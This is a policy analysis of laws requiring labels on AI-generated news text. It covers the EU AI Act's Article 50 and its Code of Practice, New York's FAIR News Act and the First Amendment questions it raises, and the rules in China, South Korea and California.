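Under Article 50(5), the label must be clear and distinguishable, and readers must get it by the time they first encounter the text. It must also meet the accessibility rules that already apply to the publisher. The Commission takes this to mean that readers must be able to notice and understand the label without special tools and without doing anything to find it. That excludes a note that appears only when readers hover over it, as CNET's first one did, and means that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark.

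For text, first exposure means the start of the article, so a note at the foot comes too late. The EU's choice is sensible because a reader who learns at the end that nobody checked an article has already absorbed its contents. This holds even though most participants in the Trusting News experiment noticed labels at the foot.

### The Code of Practice

Publishers who want more precise instructions can sign a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The code has one section for providers and one for deployers. According to the Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants.

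The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) offers deployers a free icon built around the capital letters "AI". One version includes the word "generated", another includes "modified", and a basic version lets deployers add their own text or a link to more information. In user tests in several EU countries, icons with a word were clearer and easier to notice than icons without one. Signatories may design their own label, as long as "AI" is its main visual element.

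The label can go above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning that gives publication details. If AI produced only part of the text, the publisher may label just that part. For single words and brief phrases, a notice elsewhere on the page is enough. The experts also recommend a second layer that readers can open for details of what AI did, like the expandable label that some participants in the Dutch study suggested.

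When a label is compulsory, the reason is usually that nobody reviewed the text, but none of the icons shows this. Bontcheva and colleagues write that the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. In practice it will often be a good clue to trustworthiness, because European publishers can leave the label off text they have reviewed, so many labelled articles will be unchecked. Altay and Gilardi's participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done everything, which would usually be close to the truth for a compulsory EU label.

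Some publishers, such as Fortune, label articles they have reviewed because they want to be open about using AI. Their label would look the same as the one on an unreviewed article, so readers who learned to distrust the icon would distrust these publishers too. This gives careful newsrooms a new reason to stop disclosing their use of AI.

### What the experts dropped from the drafts

The code also sets out how signatories should document the exemption. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or press council may use their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and outlines the staff and measures for review. They do not have to record individual reviews. The first draft of the code was stricter on this and several other points.

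| Point | First draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Records of review | Date of approval and a reference to the approved version | A general policy, with no record of individual reviews |
| Media companies | Same records as everyone else | Existing procedures are enough |
| Kinds of AI use | Two compulsory categories, "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" | "Generated" or "modified", as a recommendation |
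| Place of the label on text | Could follow the last sentence | All the examples are at or near the start |
| Reports of missing labels | Signatories had to provide a confidential channel | A channel is only recommended |

The loss of the date and version record matters most. Newsrooms could have kept this record easily, because publishing systems commonly log who approved which version and when. A log can reveal the cases the law is supposed to catch, where nobody opened a text before publication or the text changed after sign-off, although it can't show that an editor checked the facts.

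The code's final wording also has a logical flaw. Under the Act, a text is exempt from labelling only if it has had review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but the code's labelling rules apply only to text that has neither. If a well-known publisher releases a text that nobody reviewed, the Act requires a label but the code's definition does not cover it. The code does not replace the Act, so a signatory would be unwise to rely on this gap.

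Another sentence in the code seems to demand too much. Both drafts asked for records from signatories who wanted "to rely on the exception". The final version drops that phrase and commits all signatories other than media companies to policies for human review. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, also summarises the commitment without that condition. Taken literally, it would require these signatories to review their AI-generated text, even if they would rather label it. The experts can hardly have intended this, since the European Commission insists that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

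Few news publishers have signed. The list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November has 266 signatories, 219 of them for the deployers' section. They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt, and the Greek publishers Alter Ego Media, Dimokratia and Estia. The list does not include the big news agencies AFP, AP, dpa or Reuters. Advertising agencies, consultancies and software firms are much more common than news publishers, and companies such as Lufthansa and Bulgari have also signed.

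A large newspaper has little reason to sign, because it can claim the exemption through its existing procedures and needs no icon for text it never has to label.

### Should edited text be exempt?

Press freedom is the most obvious argument for the exemption. An authority that could demand to know how a newspaper drafted each article might also learn about its sources and unpublished material, and a hostile government could abuse that power. The code therefore states that its rules on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

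A label also adds less to a reviewed article than to text on an anonymous site, because a reader harmed by an error in the reviewed article knows whom to hold accountable, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. AP's automated earnings stories, for example, deserved trust more because editors were responsible for them than because a note disclosed the automation.

Broadcasters argue that too many labels would defeat the purpose of labelling. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) describes a letter from the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, and several groups representing private ones. The EBU's lawyer Sophia Wistehube said that if warnings appear everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". The letter was about deepfakes, not text, and broadcasters have an interest in labelling less. The argument is still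 plausible for text, but none of the experiments on AI labels in news lasted long enough to test it.

Another advantage of the exemption is that it encourages review. Labels slightly reduce trust in publishers, so a site that now publishes unread AI text has a reason to pay someone to check it. If every AI-generated text needed the same label, checking it would not prevent that loss of trust.

The main argument against the exemption is that it leaves most edited AI text unlabelled. The BBC's policy would require the reporter in the earlier example, who rewrote half of a chatbot's draft, to disclose the AI use. EU law would not require this if someone had reviewed the article properly, so the legal duty is weaker than some newsrooms' voluntary rules. If the 95 undisclosed articles in the American audit had appeared in Europe, the law would have required labels only on those of public interest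 that nobody had properly reviewed, and outsiders can't tell how many that would be.

The exemption is also based on the assumption that readers care about AI use only when nobody has checked the result. But most readers want a notice whenever AI has written a story, and some seem to object to AI for reasons unrelated to errors. The law gives these readers no way to avoid reviewed AI text.

A more practical objection is that the publisher decides for itself whether its review was good enough. Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, written by a chatbot and checked by an editor, or published in breach of the law. Sites that depend on cheap articles will look for the cheapest review that qualifies, and advice to website owners already focuses on the exemptions. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026), published in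 Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who want their pages to rank highly on Google, presents the rules as four ways to qualify for an exemption.

On balance, there is a good case for some exemption, but only a weak one for an exemption that requires no records. Restoring the requirement to record the date and version would answer much of the practical objection. An authority could ask for the record after a complaint, and it would contain nothing about a newspaper's sources. The requirement would not help readers who want to avoid AI text altogether, who would need a different law.

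### Fines and the first four months

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, are mainly responsible for enforcing the labelling requirement. The Commission's AI Office has a limited role, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, so European readers, unlike those in Britain and America, can complain about a missing label even if the text is accurate.

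If a company has signed the code, the authorities will focus on whether it follows the code. Other companies can expect more requests for information and have to show by other means that they comply with the law. Authorities may also consider a company's commitments under the code when they set a fine.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, but a small website with a turnover of €200,000 could face no more than €6,000. A site of that size can publish thousands of unreviewed articles, so the limit is low for some of the publishers that most need deterring.

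Deployers had no grace period, because the transition that ended on 2 December 2026 covered only the providers' duty to add machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. Publishers do not need to label texts they published before August, but a text that AI wrote in July needs a label if the publisher released it in September without review.

Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, described the August date as when the Act moved "from principle into enforcement". By early December, no authority appears to have announced a fine for an unlabelled text. Four months is a short time for a case, and authorities may be investigating without publicity. But such cases will be hard to start and prove. An unlabelled AI-generated article looks like any other, so somebody first has to suspect it. The publisher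 can then reply that an editor reviewed it, and the code does not require a record that would show otherwise.

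## Can an American law make news publishers label AI-generated text?

In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, which would require labels on AI-generated news even after an editor had reviewed it. EU law normally does not require labels in that case. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, the bill has advanced further than any other state bill on AI in the news media. If it becomes law, publishers will almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, and they will probably win. Even if they lost, they might have to label very little, because the bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright, and a modest amount of human writing is probably enough for that.

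Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill. It was still awaiting her decision on 1 October, according to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), and she appears to have announced no decision by early December. The bill would take effect on the sixtieth day after becoming law, so by 1 March 2027.

### What the bill requires

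Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. It passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The table is based on the final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025).

| Part of the rule | FAIR News Act |
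|---|---|
| Trigger | Generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" the content, and the content is not eligible for copyright registration |
| Wording | That generative AI substantially created the content |
| Placement | Conspicuously at the top of the page, or spoken at the start of audio |
| Who must disclose | Not stated, but presumably the publisher or broadcaster |
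| Checking | The state's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas |
| Penalty | A court order, plus $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one |

The bill covers any publication or programme that provides news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment, in any medium, if people in New York can access it. It applies to outlets of any size, with or without an editor, so a one-person newsletter would have the same duty as The New York Times, and so would a foreign website that New Yorkers can open. Template software such as Quakebot probably falls outside the bill, because the bill defines generative AI as models that imitate the data they learned from.

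The bill's labelling requirement is badly drafted. It provides that the content "shall conspicuously imprint" a notice about itself, so it never names the person who must add the label. This matters when several organisations handle a story. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* warns that a station could be liable for a national or international story from another supplier, even if it did not know that AI had been used. The bill has no exception for such cases. A judge could still waive the fine, since the court "may" impose one, and news agencies could promise their customers to flag AI-generated stories. But a small station would still depend on the judge being lenient or the agency flagging stories accurately.

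The bill does not define an offence either. If each unlabelled article counts as one, a site with 1,000 of them could owe almost $5 million. That would deter small sites that publish AI text in bulk much better than the EU's turnover-based fines, provided that someone can find their owners. But $1,000 is trivial for a large newspaper that forgets one label.

### What the legislature cut

The New York State Senate bill that Fahy introduced in July 2025 was mainly about journalists' jobs. Its original text required employers to tell journalists when and how they used generative AI, and to get journalists' consent before letting anyone train AI on their work. It barred employers from using AI to replace journalists or cut their hours. It also required them to protect confidential sources from AI tools that could access newsroom material.

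The original text also required a person with the authority to approve, reject or change AI-generated content to review it before a publisher could release it with its label. New York would thus have required both review and a label, as the Swiss Press Council does, whereas the EU generally accepts either. The sponsors still presented human review as part of the bill in a New York State Senate announcement in February 2026.

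The legislature then removed everything except the label. An intermediate New York State Senate version had no enforcement section, and the final one added the attorney general's powers. Under the final bill, a publisher can lawfully post an AI-generated article that nobody has read, as long as it is labelled.

The unions that campaigned for the bill therefore got very little of what they wanted for their members. In May 2026, the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) praised rules on human review, notice to workers and a right to opt out, none of which is in the final text. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York (2026), welcomed the result as "an important first step". That is reasonable for a union that expects to keep negotiating, but it also suggests that the unions do not think a label is enough.

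Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild hopes the law will hold newsrooms to their own guidelines, but the final text would do so only in part. A publisher that promised to check every AI draft and then checked none would not break this law if it labelled the articles. A newsroom that promised to disclose any AI use could drop that promise and disclose only what the bill required.

### What copyright has to do with it

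American copyright protects only what people create. Calvert (2026) explains in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* that a work generated entirely by AI gets no protection. But he quotes the US Copyright Office as holding that a larger copyrightable work keeps its protection when it includes AI-generated material.

An article can therefore be eligible for copyright even if AI wrote most of it. Copyright covers only the human contribution, but that contribution can be small. In Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), the Supreme Court required only a minimal degree of creativity. Choosing and arranging material can also count. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is normally not enough by itself. Checking facts is presumably not enough either.

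A court could apply the exemption only to the human-written passages of an article and require a label for the rest. This is unlikely. AI-written passages are never eligible for copyright, so this reading would exempt almost nothing that the bill covers. Fahy also told the Senate that articles eligible for copyright would fall outside the Act.

The exemption produces odd results compared with the EU's. The table assumes that the article covers a matter of public interest and that its publisher accepts editorial responsibility for it.

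| How the publisher made the article | Label in New York? | Label in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it and nobody read it | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot wrote it, and an editor checked every fact but changed nothing | Probably | No |
| A chatbot wrote it, and a reporter rewrote half for style without checking the facts | Probably not | Yes |
| A reporter wrote a story, and an AI tool produced a new version that nobody checked | Probably not | Yes |

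New York would let publishers omit the label when people rewrite AI-generated text, while the EU lets them omit it when people check the text. A reader worried about mistakes like CNET's $10,300 would be better off with the EU's rule, since a rewritten sentence can still be wrong. CNET's explainers might well not have needed a label under New York's rule, because editors wrote the outlines and could mix the tool's sentences with their own. The McClatchy tool that adapts reporters' stories belongs in the last row of the table whenever nobody checks its output. Its versions probably keep enough of the reporter's expression to be eligible for copyright, so the Sacramento Bee could omit the label from the stories its reporters refused to sign.

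The American newspaper audit gives a rough idea of how much text the exemption would cover. About 43 per cent of the articles its detector flagged were classed as mixed, and if these really contain human-written passages, nearly all would be exempt. Some of the others would be exempt too, because reporters had chosen and arranged the quotations or edited the draft. The bill would require hardly any labels on the opinion pages of the three national newspapers, where almost all the flagged articles were mixed.

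The share of text exempt from labelling would probably grow once the law was in force. Since the duty applies only to content without copyright, a publisher that prints the label in effect announces that anyone may copy the article. It can avoid both the label and the loss of copyright by having someone add a few original paragraphs. The New York State Broadcasters Association expects the law to have little practical effect because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. Labels would remain mainly on fully automated text, such as some weather forecasts and the output of sites with no staff. Those labels would be useful, but the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* promises much more when it says that news organisations must "fully disclose" their use of generative AI.

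### Can a state put words in a newspaper?

American courts treat laws that compel speech much like laws that forbid it. When a law compels speech that the First Amendment fully protects, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. Most laws fail this test. Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, expects a court to apply it to the FAIR News Act.

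The leading case about newspapers is Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974). The Herald had attacked Pat Tornillo, a candidate for Florida's legislature, and a state law entitled him to a free reply in the paper. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. It held that "the choice of material to go into a newspaper" belongs to editors, and that the cost of printing replies might lead them to avoid controversial subjects.

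Supporters can fairly say that Tornillo does not settle the matter, because a one-line label is a much smaller imposition than an opponent's article and contains a fact instead of an opinion. But the Supreme Court has held that compelling statements of fact also burdens speech. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), it rejected a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, even though the figure was true and donors might have wanted it. The Court added in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. The footnote is the more helpful part of the ruling for New York, because a short statement about who is speaking resembles a short statement about what wrote the text.

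Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press denies that the label is neutral. The bill singles out one technology, and he argues that a newsroom forced to mention it has to take a position in a public controversy. This seems overstated, since a newspaper could print the label and add that it is proud of its AI tools. But the experiments on AI labels support a weaker version of his point. The label slightly lowers readers' trust, so the bill would require a newspaper to print a true statement that makes its own work less persuasive.

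### The easier test for advertisements

States have much more freedom to regulate commercial speech, which roughly means speech that proposes a sale. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Such a law need only be reasonably related to preventing deception, provided that the disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, acknowledges that courts have upheld country-of-origin labels on meat on this basis, but FIRE thinks the exception could not justify labels on AI-generated speech in general.

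NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) narrowed the exception. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that Zauderer did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services, not the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court found this rule unjustified even under the easier test, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice could drown out a centre's own message.

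The FAIR News Act compares quite well with California's law. The label describes the publisher's own product and takes one sentence. CNET's corrected articles show that the harm is real. Whether the label is "uncontroversial" depends on whether the topic or only the fact on the label has to be beyond dispute. The role of AI in journalism is controversial, but a newspaper usually knows whether a chatbot wrote a particular article.

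Supporters can also cite a recent New York ruling. In August 2026, federal judge John Cronan dismissed a challenge by Elon Musk's X Corp. to a state law that makes social media companies disclose how they deal with hate speech and disinformation. The law only required companies to "speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026), from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that the judge regarded the disclosures as commercial speech, even though the policies they described were controversial. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that sells subscriptions might have to be truthful about how it makes its articles.

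But in 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states found a similar Californian law probably unconstitutional. The New York ruling also concerned reports about company policies, whereas the FAIR News Act would put a state-mandated sentence at the top of each news article. News articles are not commercial speech merely because publishers sell them. Rottman makes the same distinction when supporters cite Hochul's approval of labels for AI-generated performers in advertisements.

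Another case about editorial policies is before the appeals court that covers New York. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble are challenging a state law that requires platforms to let users report hateful content. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that forced disclosure of editorial standards burdens publishers "twice over", because it makes some speech riskier to distribute and stops them explaining their practices in their own words. New York's highest court has since interpreted the law as requiring only a general reporting tool, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2026). That interpretation makes the law easier to defend, and a ruling could rest on it and be of little help to newspapers.

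### Would the label serve the state's reasons for it?

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to defend the reasons in the bill's opening section. The legislature found that AI-generated content contains false or misleading material and plagiarises its sources. It also declared a strong interest in preserving "human news work".

The label fits the first reason badly. The bill would require it on an AI-written article that an editor had checked line by line, but not on a half-rewritten article full of errors. The experiments do not help the state either, because an AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. The state could argue that unreviewed AI text may contain more errors than other text, but it would need evidence, and the bill does not distinguish between reviewed and unreviewed text.

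The exemption also weakens the second reason. CNET's tool had reworded sentences from Forbes Advisor. If a human editor reworked such an article further, it could be published without a label even though it kept the copied ideas and structure.

Protecting jobs may be the hardest reason to defend in court. The original bill protected jobs directly, but only the label requirement remains, and it can protect journalists mainly by making AI-generated articles less attractive to readers or publishers. A court would be suspicious of a law that compels newspapers to discourage people from reading some of their articles in order to benefit the journalists who write the others.

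The sponsors also say the label will restore public trust in news. Calvert doubts it, because distrust of journalists is older than generative AI and varies by party. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 61 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans had confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest. A label could still be worthwhile if it helped readers judge which news to trust, but nobody has shown that it would.

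The simplest remaining reason for the label is that most readers want to know whether AI generated the text. In International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy (1996), the federal appeals court for New York considered a similar argument for a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It ruled that consumers' curiosity was not enough to justify even an accurate label on a commercial product. The court later limited that ruling to laws with no other purpose, so it would not defeat the FAIR News Act by itself. But New York would have to rely on its other reasons for the label, which the label does not serve well.

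A law limited to unreviewed text would fit the concern about accuracy better, but it may also be more intrusive. It would still compel newspapers to speak, and the state would have to ask how carefully an editor had read an article, which is closer to the editorial judgement that Tornillo protects.

### "Substantially"

Publishers could also challenge the bill as too vague. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it requires, and courts are especially strict when the law affects speech. Calvert objects that the bill does not explain how much AI use is substantial, so the attorney general could decide after publication. Republican senator George Borrello raised the same problem in the Senate. Fahy replied that assistance such as spell-checking would not count, but that does not resolve harder cases.

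The vagueness matters, but less than it seems to, because of the copyright exemption. If a reporter has written or rewritten enough of an article to make it eligible for copyright, nobody needs to decide whether AI's share was substantial. But it can be unclear whether an article is eligible. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that eligibility depends on the facts of each case, so a newsroom might need a legal judgement on every article and image. It predicts that publishers would either label everything or stop using AI, and that local newspapers would suffer most because they cannot afford the lawyers.

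Some of this is exaggerated. R Street mentions transcription, translation and headlines, but a reporter who transcribes an interview with AI and then writes the article herself clearly doesn't have to label it. Publishers also have the third option of doing some rewriting. Still, the concern about small newspapers is sound. The audit found that a much larger share of their text is AI-generated than at big newspapers, and a threatened fine of $5,000 is harder for them to ignore. Defensive labelling would also make the label less informative, because readers would see it on articles that people had mostly written.

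### The attorney general's subpoena

A publisher may face an investigation even if the exemption covers its article. An attorney general who suspects that an article needed a label can issue subpoenas before going to court. To show that the article was exempt, the publisher might have to produce drafts, prompts and editing records. Calvert quotes Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, who fears that the state could investigate how journalists gather and report stories. FIRE adds that newspapers might hesitate to criticise the officials who enforce the law.

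Supporters can reply that if nobody checks compliance, the rule would be no more useful than the voluntary policies it is meant to improve on. New York's law protecting journalists' confidential sources would presumably also limit what the attorney general could obtain. But drafts can reveal a lot without naming a source, and an investigation can be costly even if it ends without a fine. The danger is greater in a state whose officials are hostile to the press, and Calvert notes that legislators elsewhere are expected to copy the bill's language.

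Rottman also worries that a court could issue an injunction to halt the publication of an unlabelled article. The text is somewhat milder, because the order would restrain the violation, which a publisher could end by adding the label. However, the court could also forbid "any further violation", and the attorney general would not need to prove that anyone had been harmed. A newspaper under such an order could be in contempt of court the next time it made a labelling mistake.

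The law would be hardest to enforce against the publishers that most need supervision. Fahy told the Senate that soon after she introduced the FAIR News Act, a website with no named directors or sources posted an apparently AI-generated story saying the bill had already passed. The act would cover that site, but the attorney general would first have to find its owner. The state's established newspapers would be easier to find because they print their addresses.

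### Hochul's veto of an accuracy warning

On 20 November 2026 Hochul vetoed a different AI disclosure bill, which would have required generative AI systems to show users a conspicuous on-screen warning that their output "may be inaccurate". According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, the bill's two sponsors proposed it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including them. The legislature passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

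Hochul wrote that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and might raise constitutional and practical problems. It would have applied to artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, replied that he had worked with the industry on wording flexible enough for different platforms and hoped for a compromise in 2027.

Her reasoning could count against the FAIR News Act. A warning on a chatbot's screen is easier to defend under Zauderer than a label on a newspaper article, because the warning describes a commercial product. Any constitutional doubts she has about the warning should therefore be stronger for the label. The Act also defines "news media" to include entertainment programming, so a partly fictional programme made with AI might need a label unless it was eligible for copyright. The Act's supporters can answer that most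 of what it covers is factual, and that its exemptions make it less sweeping than the bill she rejected.

Hochul has supported other AI regulation despite the veto. Shortly afterwards, she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and said that AI would be a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The Post-Journal had written in June that she was likely to sign the FAIR News Act, partly because she had supported labels in advertising.

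She could also seek a chapter amendment, in which she signs a bill and legislators agree to change it the following year. She negotiated at least five among the 61 bills she finished in November, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. An amendment to the FAIR News Act could define "substantially", exclude entertainment or limit the attorney general's subpoenas. It could not easily remove the main constitutional problem, because even a well-drafted version would require newspapers to print a sentence chosen by the state.

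## How do China, South Korea and California treat AI-generated text?

China has the broadest rule of the three. It requires labels on AI-generated text even if an editor has checked it, whereas the EU exempts publishers from labelling text that an editor has checked. South Korea requires labels from companies that offer AI services, but apparently not from newspapers that use them. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

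### China's two labels

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They have only 14 articles, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English. Most of the detail is in a mandatory national standard that took effect the same day. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard and describes mandatory standards as having almost the force of law. According to the regulator's announcement, reposted by zgm.cn, labels should alert people to AI content and help the authorities trace it to its source. The measures therefore require both a visible label and a machine-readable mark.

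The visible label on a text must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generation or synthesis, unless it is a superscript "AI". "AI generated" is enough, but a publisher could presumably include those words in a longer note about who checked the article. The label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, and an AI service can instead show a notice beside the text. The standard requires a clear font and colour. It sets no minimum size for labels on text, but lettering on images must be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side.

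A small raised "AI" after the last word of a 2,000-word article would therefore seem to comply, although many readers would take it for a footnote marker. This rule is much weaker than the EU's, under which readers must learn about the AI before they start reading.

The machine-readable mark goes into the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It records the level of certainty that AI made the content, the AI service that produced it, the platform that distributed it, and the number each of them assigned to it. It has no field for the writer, whom a byline would name, or for an editor who checked the text. Watermarks in the content itself are optional.

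### From the chatbot to the platform

The AI service adds both labels. If it lets people download or copy the text, the file must contain the visible label too. Anyone who then publishes the text on an online platform must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. The platform checks the file and adds its own notice based on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers | Code in the metadata |
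|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identify the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

It is odd that people who say they used AI get only a "may be" label, since they probably know better than anyone whether they did. The last row is more worrying, because a platform's software could publicly label an article as suspected AI text when a person wrote it unaided. The measures prohibit harming others through improper labelling but set out no procedure for disputing a label.

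A user can ask the AI service for text without a visible label. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The user doesn't have to give a reason or promise that anyone will review the text. But the metadata must stay, and the user must still declare the text when publishing it on a platform. The exception therefore only postpones the visible label, which would suit a newsroom that wants to edit a clean draft and add the label at the end.

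### Editing and news outlets

None of the 14 articles exempts text that a person has reviewed, edited or taken responsibility for. Under these rules, CNET's explainers and Business Insider's AI-drafted briefs would have needed labels no matter how carefully editors had checked them.

However, the measures don't specify how much AI text makes an article AI-generated, whereas New York's bill at least sets a rough threshold with the word "substantially". A reporter who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft should probably label the article, but it's unclear whether she should if she keeps only one of its sentences. The measures forbid anyone to delete a label "maliciously", which suggests that an editor who has honestly rewritten everything can remove it, but they don't state this explicitly.

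The rule may also reach text that a person wrote and AI polished. The national standard lists typical services that need a visible label because they could mislead the public, including writing tools that "generate or edit text" while imitating a person. A newspaper that used such a tool only to tidy its reporters' prose could need the same label as a site that publishes raw chatbot output.

News outlets have no exemption either, but their duties on their own websites are less clear. The measures apply to online services that fall under any of three earlier regulations. One of these, the Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), does not cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, and any special state rules on news publishing take precedence over it. Another, the Deep Synthesis Provisions (2022), applies to anyone who uses content-generating technology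 to provide an internet information service, which could well include a news site. A newspaper that posts its articles on someone else's platform is a user there and must declare AI-generated text like any other user. The measures cover online services, so printed newspapers appear to fall outside them.

The measures set no fines of their own and leave breaches to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other laws. Some checks happen before an article is written. App stores must ask developers whether they offer generative AI and then check their labelling materials, and AI companies must submit such materials when they register their algorithms or undergo a safety assessment. These checks can catch a chatbot that adds no labels, but they are much less useful against a website owner who copies the chatbot's text without the label.

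### South Korea: the tool's owner, not its user

Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires an "AI business operator" to indicate that generative AI produced its output. The term covers companies that develop and provide AI, such as OpenAI, and companies that build AI products or services on someone else's system. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government guidelines, gives the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. The YouTuber is a "user", not an operator, and has no duty to label the videos.

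A newspaper that publishes AI-generated articles is presumably a user too. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, quotes no example about the press, but reports that the science ministry's guidelines exclude businesses whose products or services are things they have made with AI. An article fits that description. A newspaper that gave its subscribers a chatbot, however, would be offering an AI service. In South Korea, Politico would therefore probably have had to label the reports subscribers generated with its Report-Builder, but not its AI-written homepage summaries.

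Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the ministry has misread the Act. He argues that an "AI use business operator" most naturally means a business that uses AI in its work, like a "deployer" in EU law, and that the guidelines don't bind the courts. Even if a court agreed with him, a newspaper could argue that it provides articles, not AI products.

The rules for text also require little of the companies they cover. A chatbot can meet them with a logo or an opening notice. A document-drafting service needs a logo and a notice before use, but doesn't have to label each text. If the user downloads the text as a file, the company must put a statement in the document's header or a mark in its metadata, and with metadata it must also tell the user at least once. The reporter who typed the prompt is therefore told about the AI, but readers of the finished article may not be,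 and Shin & Kim note that there is no legal basis for punishing a user who removes the marks. A stricter rule requires labels that people can recognise without software, but it covers only realistic sound, images and video.

Park's own article discloses its use of AI more fully than Korean law would require. In the opening footnote, he names Gemini 3 as the model he used to improve his English and prints his prompt, which included an instruction not to change the substance. Few newsroom notes are as informative, though an academic footnote has more room than a byline.

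South Korea's maximum fine for a labelling breach is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to eWeek's *South Korea Passes ‘World’s First’ Law to Label AI-Generated Content*. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the ministry has suspended investigations and fines under the transparency rules for at least a year, so nobody is likely to be fined before late January 2027. The US International Trade Administration mentions an exception to the suspension for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations, which an unlabelled news article would rarely cause.

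The Act may change before fines begin. South Korea's presidential AI council, which includes Park, has told the ministry to revise the transparency duties and divide responsibilities more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers. If deployers become responsible for labels, that duty could fall on newspapers.

### California leaves text out

California passed its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in 2024. The Act was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but in 2025 Assembly Bill 853 postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's labelling duty also began. It covers companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer users the option of a visible label. They must also provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether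 the company's system made or altered a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

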